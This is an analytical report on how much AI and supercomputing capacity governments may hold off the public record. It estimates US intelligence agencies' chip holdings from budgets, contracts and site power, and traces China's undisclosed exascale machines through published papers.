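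Some owners think the Linpack test is a waste of time, as the managers of Blue Waters did. They had a point, because a Linpack score can be a poor guide to a computer's speed on other work. A second benchmark, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), imitates scientific programs that spend most of their time fetching data from memory. LineShine reaches 22 petaflops on it, about 1 per cent of its Linpack score. Japan's Fugaku ranks ninth on Linpack, with a fifth of LineShine's speed, but third on HPCG, with 16 petaflops. An agency whose programs mostly shift and compare binary digits would learn even less from a Linpack score than a weather service would.

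Companies account for far more of the missing computing power than either group. Pilz and colleagues point out that a Linpack run takes engineers and an expensive machine away from work that earns money. Companies that want publicity can instead write a blog post vague enough that competitors don't learn how many such machines they have.

Microsoft is an exception. Its Eagle, a cloud machine with H100 chips, ranked seventh in June 2026 with 561 petaflops. The list doesn't give the number of chips, but the core count implies 14,400, so each chip did about 39 trillion operations a second. xAI's Colossus has never been in the top ten. If its 200,000 chips in early 2025 had each performed as well as Eagle's, it would have scored about 7.8 exaflops, three and a half times as much as LineShine. A machine that size would lose some efficiency, but it would still have come first by a wide margin.

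The list also includes many machines that are tiny by AI companies' standards. A Samsung cluster ranked 363rd in June 2026, and its core count works out at just 80 H100s, which fit in ten servers. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) accurately describes the list as the machines that "happened to submit benchmark results". TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems in November 2026, the fewest ever by a wide margin. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links this to AI data centres taking the new hardware.

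### Machines that the rules exclude

The editors accept only general-purpose systems, which they define as machines that can solve a range of scientific problems. They also reject computers assembled just for the test and limit how much of a vendor's total may come from machines at the vendor's own sites.

The general-purpose rule matters most for intelligence agencies. A device like WindsorGreen would fail it. Even without the rule, a chip that can only test keys could not run Linpack, because it has no circuits for 64-bit arithmetic. The list therefore excludes by design the type of machine for which there is the best public evidence of an NSA lead. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know about codebreaking, but it hardly matters for AI, since such devices can't train a model.

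### A test in the wrong arithmetic

The 64-bit rule is a bigger problem for judging AI capability. The editors forbid three shortcuts: using faster methods of multiplying matrices, calculating at low precision and then repeatedly correcting the result, and imitating 64-bit arithmetic with whole numbers. The ban keeps scores comparable over the decades, but the scores therefore leave out the circuits that make a machine good at AI.

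A separate benchmark, HPL-MxP, allows the second shortcut. The computer first solves the equations roughly in a fast, coarse format and then improves the answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit one. The results for June 2026, from TOP500, differ greatly from the main ranking. (The HPL-MxP results list El Capitan with a Linpack score of 1.742 exaflops, while the main ranking has 1.809.)

| Machine | Linpack rank | Linpack (exaflops) | HPL-MxP (exaflops) | Gain |
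|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 1 | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 times |
| El Capitan (United States) | 2 | 1.742 | 16.7 | 9.6 times |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 9 | 0.442 | 2.0 | 4.5 times |
| CHIE-4 (SoftBank, Japan) | 21 | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 times |

LineShine's gain of 3.6 is about what a processor without special matrix circuits should achieve, which supports the slower of the two estimates of its usefulness for AI. CHIE-4 is the only one of the four built mainly from recent AI chips. Its core count implies 4,088 Nvidia B200s. Each ran at about 33 trillion operations a second on Linpack, slower than the older H100s in Eagle, although a B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. An agency that bought the best available AI chips might therefore get a disappointing Linpack score, and would have even less reason to submit it.

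The HPL-MxP benchmark is closer to AI work, but it can't replace a count of chips because few owners run it and it still tests equation solving.

### Secret owners who appeared anyway

TOP500 lists seven NSA machines under the segment "Classified". FROSTBURG, at 30.4 billion operations a second, accounts for half of their combined 61 billion. The others are three Crays, two Intel parallel machines and a small server from 1996. FROSTBURG was about half as fast as the Los Alamos machine that led the first list in 1993, so the NSA appears on the list as a major owner but not the largest. The NSA's historians described a much bigger complex, which suggests the list already missed a good deal of the agency's computing.

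Classified entries were common around the turn of the century. In June 2000, 22 of the 75 US federal systems on the list were marked as classified. The figure was 17 of 75 in November 2000 and 30 of 85 in June 2001. Outsiders therefore couldn't identify the users of between 23 and 35 per cent of the listed federal machines.

Another group, listed as *Government Classified*, consists of seven Hewlett-Packard clusters from 2005 to 2011. The fastest performed 67 trillion operations a second, and none ranked higher than 81st. They were ordinary servers, and four of them used either Gigabit Ethernet or slower processors than the best of their day, so they seem unlikely to have been a codebreaking agency's best machines. Two pairs of these clusters have identical scores to the last digit, probably because the vendor or the editors used one result for both machines in a pair.

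In November 2014, a Cray at a US government site that the list didn't name took tenth place on the TOP500, with a score of 3.57 petaflops. Most of its speed came from about 4,000 Nvidia K40 GPUs. That same year, researchers at Oxford University trained one of the world's best image-recognition networks on four GPUs. Some part of the US government therefore had about a thousand times as many suitable chips when modern AI was just taking off. But no public evidence connects the machine with AI, and GPUs were already popular for simulation, signal processing and guessing passwords.

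Such entries have become hard to find. None of the first 19 machines in the June 2026 file is labelled "Classified" or "Government", and neither were any of the top ten in November. No system has appeared under the name "Government Classified" since June 2012. The labels are not very reliable, though. El Capitan does classified work but is labelled "Research", because submitters fill in the field of application themselves.

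### Why the entries are a minimum

Secret machines were almost certainly less likely than open ones to appear on the list, so their share of these counts, roughly a quarter or a third, is not a reliable estimate of their share of all federal supercomputing.

Estimates of the number of secret machines depend heavily on what share of them appeared on the list. Suppose the June 2000 list included 90 per cent of the fast open federal machines but only 10 per cent of the secret ones. The 53 open entries would represent about 59 machines, and the 22 classified entries would represent 220. If the list included 80 per cent of the secret machines, the same 22 entries would represent only about 28. Nothing in the list favours either assumption, so it shows only that at least 22 secret machines were fast enough to qualify.

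The minimum also covers only machines fast enough to make the list on a given day. The fastest "Government Classified" cluster ranked 152nd in June 2011 and 423rd a year later, then disappeared. It may have kept working for years while newer machines pushed it off the list. By June 2026, a machine needed 2.66 petaflops to make the list. The seven NSA machines and the seven "Government Classified" clusters together would reach about a twentieth of that.

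The number of classified entries can fall even if agencies have as many computers as before. It dropped from 22 to 17 in the second half of 2000 and rose to 30 in the first half of 2001. Purchases could explain such changes, but so could one vendor's decision to start or stop reporting its secret customers.

### Searching beyond the rankings

Pilz and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by searching for any mention of AI supercomputers. They ran automated Google searches for terms such as "GPU cluster" and "AI supercomputer" over successive 12-day periods from the start of 2019 to March 2025. A language model extracted names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, producing about 2,500 possible machines, which people then checked by hand. The researchers also used company announcements, Epoch AI's database of models, and the TOP500, where they calculated the number of chips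 from core counts. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched for machines in China and Hong Kong.

To qualify for the dataset, a machine needed AI chips on a single campus and at least 1 per cent of the performance of the fastest AI supercomputer of its time. The dataset had 825 entries. After removing planned machines, likely duplicates and doubtful cases, the researchers used 470 of them to study ownership.

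The dataset covers an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of AI chips, based on outside estimates of how many existed, but coverage varies widely. It includes between 20 and 37 per cent of all the H100s and H200s that Nvidia had made by 2025, but under 4 per cent of Google's TPUs. It includes 43 per cent of Meta's chips and none of Apple's. For about half of the 25 largest known training runs, it contains a machine that could plausibly have been used.

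Pilz and colleagues think they probably cover governments much better than companies, since governments tend to be open about their projects. This assumption is reasonable for national laboratories and universities but not for an intelligence agency, because every step of the method starts with something somebody published. If an agency and its suppliers published nothing about a machine, the search could not find it.

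A footnote in the paper wrongly gives the 16-bit speed of Summit, the Oak Ridge machine that led in 2019, as 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A table in the same paper gives 3.46 × 10¹⁸, which must be right because Summit had 27,648 V100 chips, each rated by Nvidia at 125 trillion operations a second. The paper's statement that Colossus was over 50 times as fast as Summit is also correct only with the smaller figure. Anyone who relied on the footnote would think the US government's best open machine of 2019 was ten times as fast as it was, and would underestimate how quickly the companies overtook it.

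### Could secrecy explain the fall in the public share?

In the dataset, the public sector's share of AI supercomputer performance fell from about 60 per cent in 2019 to about 15 per cent in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40 per cent to about 80 per cent. Joint projects account for the rest. A machine counts as public if a government body or a university owns it, so most of the public share has nothing to do with intelligence. Computers that an agency rents from a company do not count as public.

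Someone who suspects a hidden lead could argue that the fall may have happened because governments kept buying computers as fast as the companies did but stopped disclosing their purchases.

The growth rates speak against this. The fastest publicly owned machines in the dataset did not stagnate, as one might expect if the important purchases had gone underground. Their performance grew 1.9 times a year, but that of the fastest company machines grew 2.7 times a year. Over six years this makes 47 times for the public sector and 387 times for companies. Applying those rates to a starting split of 60 to 40 gives:

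(60 × 47) ÷ (60 × 47 + 40 × 387) ≈ 15 per cent

The close match is partly luck, because the rates are for the leading machines while the shares are based on totals. Still, the companies' growth is enough to explain the whole fall without assuming any hidden machines.

The number of chips is an even bigger problem for the secrecy theory. In March 2025, the machines in the dataset had a combined 16-bit speed of about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, of which the public sector owned about 1.8 × 10²⁰. For the public share to have stayed at 60 per cent, governments would have needed another 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in secret, equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s, or seven times Colossus. This assumes that the dataset includes every company machine, but it misses most of them. If it covers 10 to 20 per cent, governments would have needed between 7 and 14 million H100s. Nvidia had made only 2.5 to 4.5 million by then,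 according to estimates collected by Pilz and colleagues.

The dataset misses 80 to 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but much of the missing part has known owners. More than 4 million of the chips were TPUs, which Google kept in its own data centres, and the dataset includes fewer than 100,000 of them. Public estimates gave eight large buyers of Nvidia chips, including Google, a combined total of more than 2 million, and the dataset includes 340,000 of those. Together, these gaps account for at least about half of the missing chips. Companies also have commercial reasons to hide machines, so the true public share may well be lower than 15 per cent.

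None of this rules out a sizeable secret cluster. Estimates of H100 production differ by 2 million chips, so an agency could have acquired 100,000 without the estimates revealing it. It would have had half as many chips as Colossus and roughly 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power. At the same cost per chip as Colossus, the hardware would have cost about $3.5 billion.

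## How much computing do US intelligence agencies have?

The US government does not publish how many AI chips its intelligence agencies own or rent. Outsiders can set rough limits based on what the agencies can afford and how much electricity their known sites can supply. Officials have also described a shortage. Figures for Colossus from March 2025 can be used to convert dollars and megawatts into numbers of chips. Its 200,000 chips cost about $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts, or about $35,000 and 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of the equipment around it.

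### What the budget could buy

The United States discloses two intelligence budget totals each year. The National Intelligence Program pays for the CIA, most of the NSA and other agencies that serve the whole government. The Military Intelligence Program pays for work that mainly supports the armed forces. The Federation of American Scientists, which collects these disclosures, puts the combined total at $63.5 billion for 2007 and $80.1 billion for 2010. For 2024 it was $106.3 billion, of which $76.5 billion went to the national programme.

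These totals don't show what each agency gets. The best public breakdown is the national programme's budget request for 2013, which Snowden gave to the Washington Post. The request was for $52.6 billion, including $14.7 billion for the CIA and $10.8 billion for the NSA.

The NSA's share was therefore about 20.5 per cent. If it got the same share in 2024, its budget was about $15.7 billion. Suppose it spent a tenth of that on AI hardware at the price xAI paid for Colossus:

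$15.7 billion × 0.1 ÷ $35,000 ≈ 45,000 chips a year

Over three years that would make about 135,000 chips. The tenth is a guess, and probably a generous one, since the same budget pays for a very large staff, listening posts around the world, buildings and all the agency's other computers. The NSA could have bought 112,000 chips a year with a quarter of its budget, or about 450,000 with all of it. Even 450,000 is less than a third of the number of H100 equivalents Colossus 2 had in November 2026.

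This method relies on a budget breakdown from 2013. The NSA's share may have changed a lot since then, and the agency also gets some of the military money. Total intelligence spending is a firmer limit. OpenAI's Abilene site cost $31.2 billion, about twice the NSA's estimated annual budget and 29 per cent of everything the United States officially spent on intelligence in 2024. An agency could spread that cost over several years, but it would still have to cut something else or find the money outside the intelligence budget.

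### What the known contracts cover

In 2021 Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the maker of El Capitan, announced a ten-year, $2 billion contract to provide the NSA with high-performance computing. The company owns and manages the machines in a commercial data centre, and the agency pays to use them. The announcement mentioned both AI and the processing of large volumes of data. At Colossus's price per chip, $2 billion would buy 57,000 chips. The real number must be much lower, because the fee also covers ordinary servers, storage and staff.

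Amazon's contracts are larger. The CIA signed a ten-year deal with Amazon in 2013, worth up to $600 million. A year later Amazon opened its Top Secret region, a group of data centres with no connection to outside networks. Amazon says it was the first commercial cloud of this kind approved for classified work. In 2020 the CIA chose Amazon and four other companies to compete for cloud work that could be worth tens of billions of dollars over fifteen years. By 2022 the NSA had also given Amazon a contract worth up to $10 billion.

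If the NSA's Amazon contract runs for ten years, like the one with Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the two contracts together are worth at most $1.2 billion a year on average. Most cloud spending goes on storage, databases and ordinary servers. If a tenth of the $1.2 billion went on AI chips, the NSA could buy about 10,000 of them in three years.

Contract values are a poor guide to how much computing agencies have. They are usually ceilings, so actual spending may be much lower, and outsiders only learn about a contract if a company announces it, a losing bidder protests or somebody leaks it. More companies are also competing for this work. In July 2026 CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, and the defence contractor Leidos announced a classified AI cloud for intelligence and defence customers. Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US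 spies* that it will run in data centres that meet the government's security standard for its most sensitive information. Konkel (2026) reported in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* that Amazon had offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits in June 2026. Such credits let an agency use more computing than its budget would suggest.

### What the power supply could run

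A building's power supply limits the number of chips inside it, whoever paid for them. The NSA's best-known site is the Utah Data Center in Bluffdale, south of Salt Lake City. Bamford reported in 2012 that it would need 65 megawatts, and the Wall Street Journal gave the same figure a year later, when electrical failures were delaying the opening. With chips like those in Colossus, the site could run at most:

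65,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW ≈ 43,000 chips

Chips have become more efficient since then. Pilz and colleagues found that AI supercomputers' performance per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 a year. If that continued for the 21 months from March 2025 to December 2026, it rose by a factor of 1.34^1.75, or about 1.67. In that case, the newest chips in Utah could do the work of about 72,000 H100s on the same electricity.

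The table applies both rates to the three NSA sites with public power figures. Construction of a new computing centre at Fort Meade started in 2013, with about 60 megawatts of power planned. The figure for Oak Ridge is Bamford's 200 megawatts, which the NSA may never have installed.

| Site | Power (megawatts) | Maximum with Colossus's chips | Maximum with late-2026 chips (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
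| Utah | 65 | 43,000 | 72,000 |
| Fort Meade (new centre) | 60 | 40,000 | 67,000 |
| Oak Ridge (as planned in 2012) | 200 | 133,000 | 223,000 |
| Total | 325 | 217,000 | 362,000 |

The true numbers are probably far below these limits. The NSA built the Utah site mainly to store and process intercepted data, so much of its power goes to disks and ordinary servers. The Fort Meade centre and the Oak Ridge buildings were meant for supercomputers, and some of those presumably still break codes. To reach 362,000, the agency would have had to replace all the hardware at the three sites with the newest chips when companies were struggling to get them.

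Older data centres also can't run the new hardware without changes. A standard cabinet of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Typical data centres of the early 2010s used air cooling and supplied perhaps a tenth of that power to each cabinet. Even a building with plenty of total power may therefore need new pipes, pumps and wiring before it can run a single cabinet.

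The table's estimates could also be too low. The three power figures are more than ten years old, and the NSA may have expanded the sites. It has large centres in Texas, Georgia, Hawaii and Colorado as well, and the CIA and the satellite agencies have their own buildings. A single unknown data centre of 30 megawatts, which is small by 2026 standards, could hold about 33,000 H100 equivalents. Six of them would match the original Colossus.

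### The chip shortage of 2026

The most direct evidence is a May 2026 New York Times article, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. Current and former officials said that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy AI chips for the intelligence agencies. New models needed more computing power than many experts had expected even a year or two earlier. People in the White House and Congress feared that a chip shortage was making the agencies fall behind in testing the models and using them for top-secret work.

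Part of the money was for data centres that could supply and cool Nvidia's Grace Blackwell "superchip", which combines a CPU with two GPUs. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed this chip, so the CIA, the NSA and other agencies that work on classified cloud networks had trouble testing or using them. Anthropic's Mythos ran better on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation, which was one reason the White House let the NSA keep using it despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

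The agencies ran their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud. Officials blamed the shortage partly on earlier Pentagon and agency budgets, which included too little money for suitable buildings. More money could not solve the problem quickly, because a cloud company can't just hand over part of a commercial site. Classified data centres are physically separate from ordinary ones and follow stricter security rules. An agency could instead use a model on an unclassified network for some problems, but former officials warned that this might expose secrets.

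Because the $9 billion needed approval from Congress, the administration was also moving $800 million from other purposes to get computing capacity sooner. At Colossus's price per chip, the $800 million would buy about 23,000 chips. Experts expected the agencies to need even larger sums later. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief data scientist at the NSA, said they needed the best chips, models and staff "on a timeline that matches the threat".

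This account is hard to reconcile with a large hidden stock of modern chips. An agency with 100,000 spare Grace Blackwells could have run the newest ChatGPT, and the White House would have had little reason to approve $9 billion for more. Several officials described the same shortage, and the details about cooling and separate networks are technically plausible.

The officials were anonymous, though, and anyone seeking $9 billion from Congress benefits from reports that the agencies are falling behind. The White House declined to discuss the shortage and dismissed the reporters' information as "unverified claims". The account also concerns the networks that ordinary analysts use. A very secret project could have its own chips, which CIA analysts would not know about and could not use. But such a project would have had to buy its hardware from the same manufacturers, using budgets that were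 already too small for the agencies' known needs.

Testing may have made the shortage worse. The Washington Sun reported in September 2026 that the NSA was spending billions of dollars that year testing AI models. Even $2 billion would be about an eighth of the agency's estimated budget and more than twice the $800 million. To test whether a model can break into a computer network, for example, an agency may let it try thousands of times, with many steps in each attempt, then pay specialists to study the results. That takes a lot of inference but not necessarily a cluster that could train a large model, and some of the money may have gone on staff or the companies' own computers. DiMolfetta reported that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary testing programme.

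### What Congress did with the request

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that Congress had approved the $9 billion. Most intelligence spending goes through Congress in classified annexes, so Congress could have approved the money without the public finding out. It might be in any of several places in the public budget documents.

On 24 June the White House asked Congress for extra money in the current budget year, including $67.1 billion for the Pentagon. Of that, $12.1 billion was for "other classified programs". The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026) notes that the request documents were too vague to tell whether the White House had asked for the same money in its 2027 budget. On 1 July members of the House subcommittee on defence spending met officials behind closed doors, and several reportedly asked for more detail.

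*War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, assumes that only about $1 billion of the classified money was for the war with Iran. It assigns the other $11.1 billion to secret purchases and to intelligence work unrelated to the war. That amount is large enough to include the $9 billion for chips, and the request came a month after the news of the White House's approval. But neither analysis mentions chips, so the connection is a guess.

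House Republicans then took up war funding through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. ABC News' *House Republicans' $95 billion Iran war package clears first hurdle* (2026) reported that the plan included $13 billion for intelligence. The House adopted it on 22 July by 216 votes to 214, according to Axios' *House GOP passes blueprint for reconciliation 3.0* (2026). This vote only allowed committees to start writing the bill, which members of both chambers expected to have trouble passing.

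The regular budget for 2027 was also unfinished. In July the House Intelligence Committee approved an authorisation bill that made AI a priority (Vance, 2026, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*). But authorisation bills set policy and spending limits, and agencies need a separate appropriations bill to get the money. The Senate's appropriations bill would provide nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies together, according to its summary (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). The bill was still a committee draft on 15 November (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense*).

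Whether Congress approved the $9 billion makes little difference to how much computing the agencies had in December 2026. Even if Congress had secretly approved everything in July, Amazon or another provider would have needed to build or refit secure data centres before installing the chips. The $9 billion is therefore mainly evidence of what the agencies lacked in 2026.

### Nine billion dollars next to the companies' spending

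The largest known AI cluster in the world cost about $7 billion in March 2025, so $9 billion would have been enough to pay for it. But the hardware cost of the leading machines was growing by a factor of 1.9 each year, according to Pilz and colleagues. At that rate, a leading cluster would cost about $21 billion by December 2026.

The full cost of a modern site is higher still. Abilene's $31.2 billion covers buildings and power equipment as well as chips. For 1.019 million H100 equivalents, that is about $31,000 each. The agencies' $9 billion would buy around 290,000 H100 equivalents at that price, or 260,000 at Colossus's. That would be a very large cluster, several times as fast as El Capitan in 16-bit arithmetic, but at most a fifth the size of Colossus 2 as of November 2026. Secure buildings also cost more than commercial ones, and several agencies would share the chips.

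The largest technology companies' budgets now exceed any intelligence budget. In February 2026 Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, forecast $175 billion to $185 billion. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery, but it is nearly twice the entire published US intelligence budget for 2024. At that rate, Amazon would spend $9 billion in about sixteen days.

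Most of the government's new capacity will probably also come from Amazon. In late 2025 the company announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in its government cloud. Converge Digest reports that construction would begin in 2026 and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across the Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. GovCloud handles sensitive but mostly unclassified work. With chips as efficient as the best of late 2026, 1.3 gigawatts could run about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, nearly as many as Colossus 2 had. That is the largest number anyone can derive from public plans, but it is a poor estimate of what intelligence agencies will get, because more than 11,000 government agencies use Amazon's cloud and the expansion includes scientific computing as well as AI.

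In August 2026, Amazon announced a more specific plan with Nvidia to build "AI factories" with 100,000 GPUs for government work classified at Impact Level 6 and above. Impact Level 6 is the Pentagon's category for cloud systems that hold information up to the Secret level. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) describes the project as part of a larger plan to install 2 million GPUs across Amazon's cloud in 2027 and 2028. Fierce Network's *AWS massively upsizes its Nvidia GPU order* reports that these are in addition to more than 1 million that Amazon had already planned to start installing in 2026. The 100,000 GPUs for classified work are therefore about 3 per cent of Amazon's announced Nvidia purchases.

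The three chip types in the wider plan are all much faster than an H100. A Blackwell Ultra does about two and a half times as many 16-bit operations a second, and a Rubin about four times as many. The 100,000 GPUs would therefore equal 250,000 to 400,000 H100s, about as much as the $9 billion request would buy. The agencies could use the new money to pay Amazon for these chips, in which case the two totals would overlap.

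### The range, and what could make it wrong

These methods give only a rough range for late 2026. The low estimate assumes that the NSA spent a tenth of its two known computing contracts on AI chips for three years, and the high estimate assumes that it spent a tenth of its whole estimated budget. The officials' complaints make the lower half of the range more likely. The times in the table assume 40 per cent utilisation and that all the chips are in one place, so they would be too short for an agency whose chips are spread over several networks.

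| Basis | H100 equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Low estimate (contracts) | 10,000 | 9 to 10 months |
| High estimate (budget) | 135,000 | 3 weeks |
| Power limit of the three NSA sites | 362,000 | 8 days |
| OpenAI's Abilene site (November 2026) | 1,019,000 | 3 days |
| Colossus 2 (November 2026) | 1,475,000 | 2 days |

The agencies could well have enough chips for the final training run of a good model, especially if their total is near the top of the range. Nothing in the public record suggests that they had as many as the leading companies. To match Colossus 2, they would have needed about eleven times the high estimate and four times the power of the three sites.

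Hidden budget lines could make the range too low. The published totals are supposed to include secret intelligence programmes, but the Pentagon also makes classified purchases of its own, and the Department of Energy pays for secret computers. In the mid-1990s, Congress learned that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites, had built up more than $1 billion in unspent funds without its knowledge. A site like Abilene would cost about thirty times that, but this would still be only 3 per cent of the nearly $1.1 trillion in the Senate's defence bill. The defence budget is big enough to hide the cost of a frontier cluster, but the chips and the gigawatt of electricity would be harder to hide.

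Rented chips are a more serious problem for the estimate, because a training run needs them for only a few months. About 32,000 chips like those in Colossus could do 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days, or 69 million chip-hours. At $3 an hour, towards the upper end of what cloud companies charged for an H100 in 2025, this would cost about $210 million, little more than 1 per cent of the NSA's estimated budget. The agency could train on public text without a classified data centre, and would need one only when it added secret material. But it would have had trouble finding that many linked chips during the shortage of 2026, and the cloud company would have noticed such a large customer, even if it didn't know who was paying.

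## What have China and other states kept off the public record?

China is the best-documented case of a state keeping supercomputers off the public record. Its machines first led the TOP500 in 2010, and Sunway TaihuLight still held first place in November 2017. Dongarra, the TOP500 editor, recalled that Chinese institutions were eager to enter because a place in the top ten was something a country could boast about, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*.

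Then the leading centres stopped submitting entries. insideHPC dates the change to 2017, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* to about 2021, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) to 2023. Owners probably stopped at different times. China still had 226 systems on the list in June 2020, many of them ordinary servers at internet companies, but TaihuLight's successor never appeared on it. Few new systems replaced the older ones as they dropped off, and by November 2026 China ranked seventh by number of systems, according to Xinhua.

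The successors did exist. In 2018 Chinese state media reported that the country had completed prototypes of three exascale machines: OceanLight in Wuxi, Tianhe-3 in Tianjin and one by the company Sugon for Shenzhen. In October 2021 The Next Platform reported that full-size versions of the first two were running. Each supposedly had a theoretical peak of about 1.3 exaflops and had reached 1.05 on Linpack. That was more than twice the score of Fugaku, which then led the TOP500. The first exascale machine on that list, the American Frontier, appeared in June 2022.

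The Linpack figures came from an anonymous source (Data Center Dynamics, *China may already have two exascale supercomputers*). Dongarra contradicted them in 2023, after attending a workshop in Beijing, when he told the South China Morning Post that China might have three exascale machines in operation but that they had "not run the benchmarks" (Ling, *US guru says China’s supercomputer power may exceed all countries*). He and his colleagues knew about the machines from research papers.

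### Working out a machine's size from a physics paper

Scientists who run a calculation on a whole supercomputer usually publish how many processors they used, because other researchers can't judge the result without that number. The Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards outstanding calculations on large machines, gave Chinese teams another reason to publish. The team that won in 2021 used OceanLight to simulate a quantum computer and reported using 41,932,800 cores.

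To turn cores into speed, outsiders needed the design of the chip. Lockwood, in *New Sunway*, describes a processor with six groups of cores, each made up of 64 computing cores and one that manages them, or 390 in all. The machine therefore had:

41,932,800 ÷ 390 = 107,520 processors

Each computing core can work on eight 64-bit numbers at once. It can multiply and add in the same step, which counts as two operations, so it does 16 per clock cycle. At 2.25 billion cycles a second, the 384 computing cores give:

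384 × 16 × 2.25 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.38 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per processor

107,520 × 1.38 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.49 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 1.49 exaflops

A later paper, *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025), gives the same speed per processor but only 102,400 processors, for a total peak of 1.42 exaflops. The 2021 estimate of 1.3 exaflops was therefore slightly low. The anonymous source's Linpack score looks plausible, because it is 74 per cent of that peak, the same share that TaihuLight reached with the same kind of design. This doesn't prove that anyone ran the test, because a well-informed person could have guessed the score by applying TaihuLight's percentage.

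The evidence for other machines is weaker. At a supercomputing conference in November 2021, the technology analyst David Kahaner presented details of both exascale systems, and some of those details matched peer-reviewed papers (Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers*). The claim that Tianhe Xingyi, a newer machine, is exascale rests only on The Next Platform's interpretation of its chips. Its specifications remain unknown (Tom's Hardware's *China uses mysterious homegrown chips for new Tianhe Xingyi supercomputer*).

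Papers can also reveal a machine that outsiders weren't looking for. In April 2026, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, described training a model of how atoms interact on two Chinese exascale computers. One was LineShine, two months before its debut on the TOP500. The other was the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS), which has 5,632 nodes with eight GPUs each. Every GPU does 32.7 trillion 64-bit operations a second, or 470 trillion in 16-bit:

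5,632 × 8 × 3.27 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic

5,632 × 8 × 4.7 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic

CNIS isn't listed among the world's top ten supercomputers, but it would rank between fourth and sixth if it reached 65 to 80 per cent of its peak on Linpack, as the leading machines do. Zhou and colleagues don't give its location, owner or chip maker, but its software is compatible with AMD's, which suggests the chips are a Chinese design related to AMD's.

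This method, like a web search for AI clusters, finds only machines that somebody has written about. It can miss those used for codebreaking, because codebreakers don't submit attacks on foreign ciphers for prizes.

### A national ranking with an anonymous leader

China also has its own ranking, the Top100, which is compiled by a national computing society and leaves out the exascale machines. insideHPC found that the same system had led it two years in a row, under a name that amounts to "supercomputing centre host system", with no city or owner. The system was listed with 160,000 CPUs and 620 petaflops. Only two of the hundred systems were new, and the faster one had 7.9 petaflops.

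The leading machine is hard to identify from its numbers. They imply 3.9 trillion operations a second per CPU, little more than a quarter of the speed of OceanLight's processors. Either the machine uses older chips or its CPU count is garbled, possibly because insideHPC relied on Google Translate. The Chinese column heading for the machine's speed normally means theoretical peak. Its score on Linpack, the benchmark that determines TOP500 rank, would be lower, so it might have ranked below the fifth place insideHPC estimated.

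The Top100 is therefore of little use for measuring China's supercomputing capacity, but it shows that the secrecy was selective. Its compilers could list a machine faster than almost any in Europe as long as its owner could not be identified.

### Was it fear of sanctions?

The usual explanation for the missing machines is that their Chinese owners feared more American sanctions, and the timing fits. According to *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet*, the two Linpack runs took place in March 2021. In April the US Commerce Department put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations, including the national centres in Wuxi and Shenzhen, on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell them. The department said they were involved in building supercomputers for the Chinese military.

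But silence did not prevent those sanctions, and it hid very little from American officials, who could read the published papers. Since Chinese leaders let scientists publish the number of processors, they were probably trying to avoid headlines rather than conceal the machines from the US government. A Chinese machine in first place would have helped any American politician argue for tighter export controls, and Dongarra speculated along these lines in 2023.

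The same article suggests that China may also have wanted to avoid publishing scores that an American machine would soon beat. Frontier was expected to reach about 1.3 exaflops, and a leak let China claim to have been first without releasing official results. That motive may have played a part, but it can't explain why China stayed silent for years and didn't publish scores for new machines either.

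The best evidence of a deliberate policy is Dongarra's report that Chinese researchers told him they weren't allowed to submit their results. His account is second-hand and he hasn't said who gave the order, but he has visited the centres and knows their designers, and nobody has offered a better-informed account. The main reason is probably fear of sanctions, along with a general reluctance to publicise their machines.

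### Why LineShine was different

When LineShine took first place in June 2026, Addison Snell, who runs the research firm Intersect360, told Reuters he was surprised that its owners had submitted it and wanted recognition, but not that China had such a machine.

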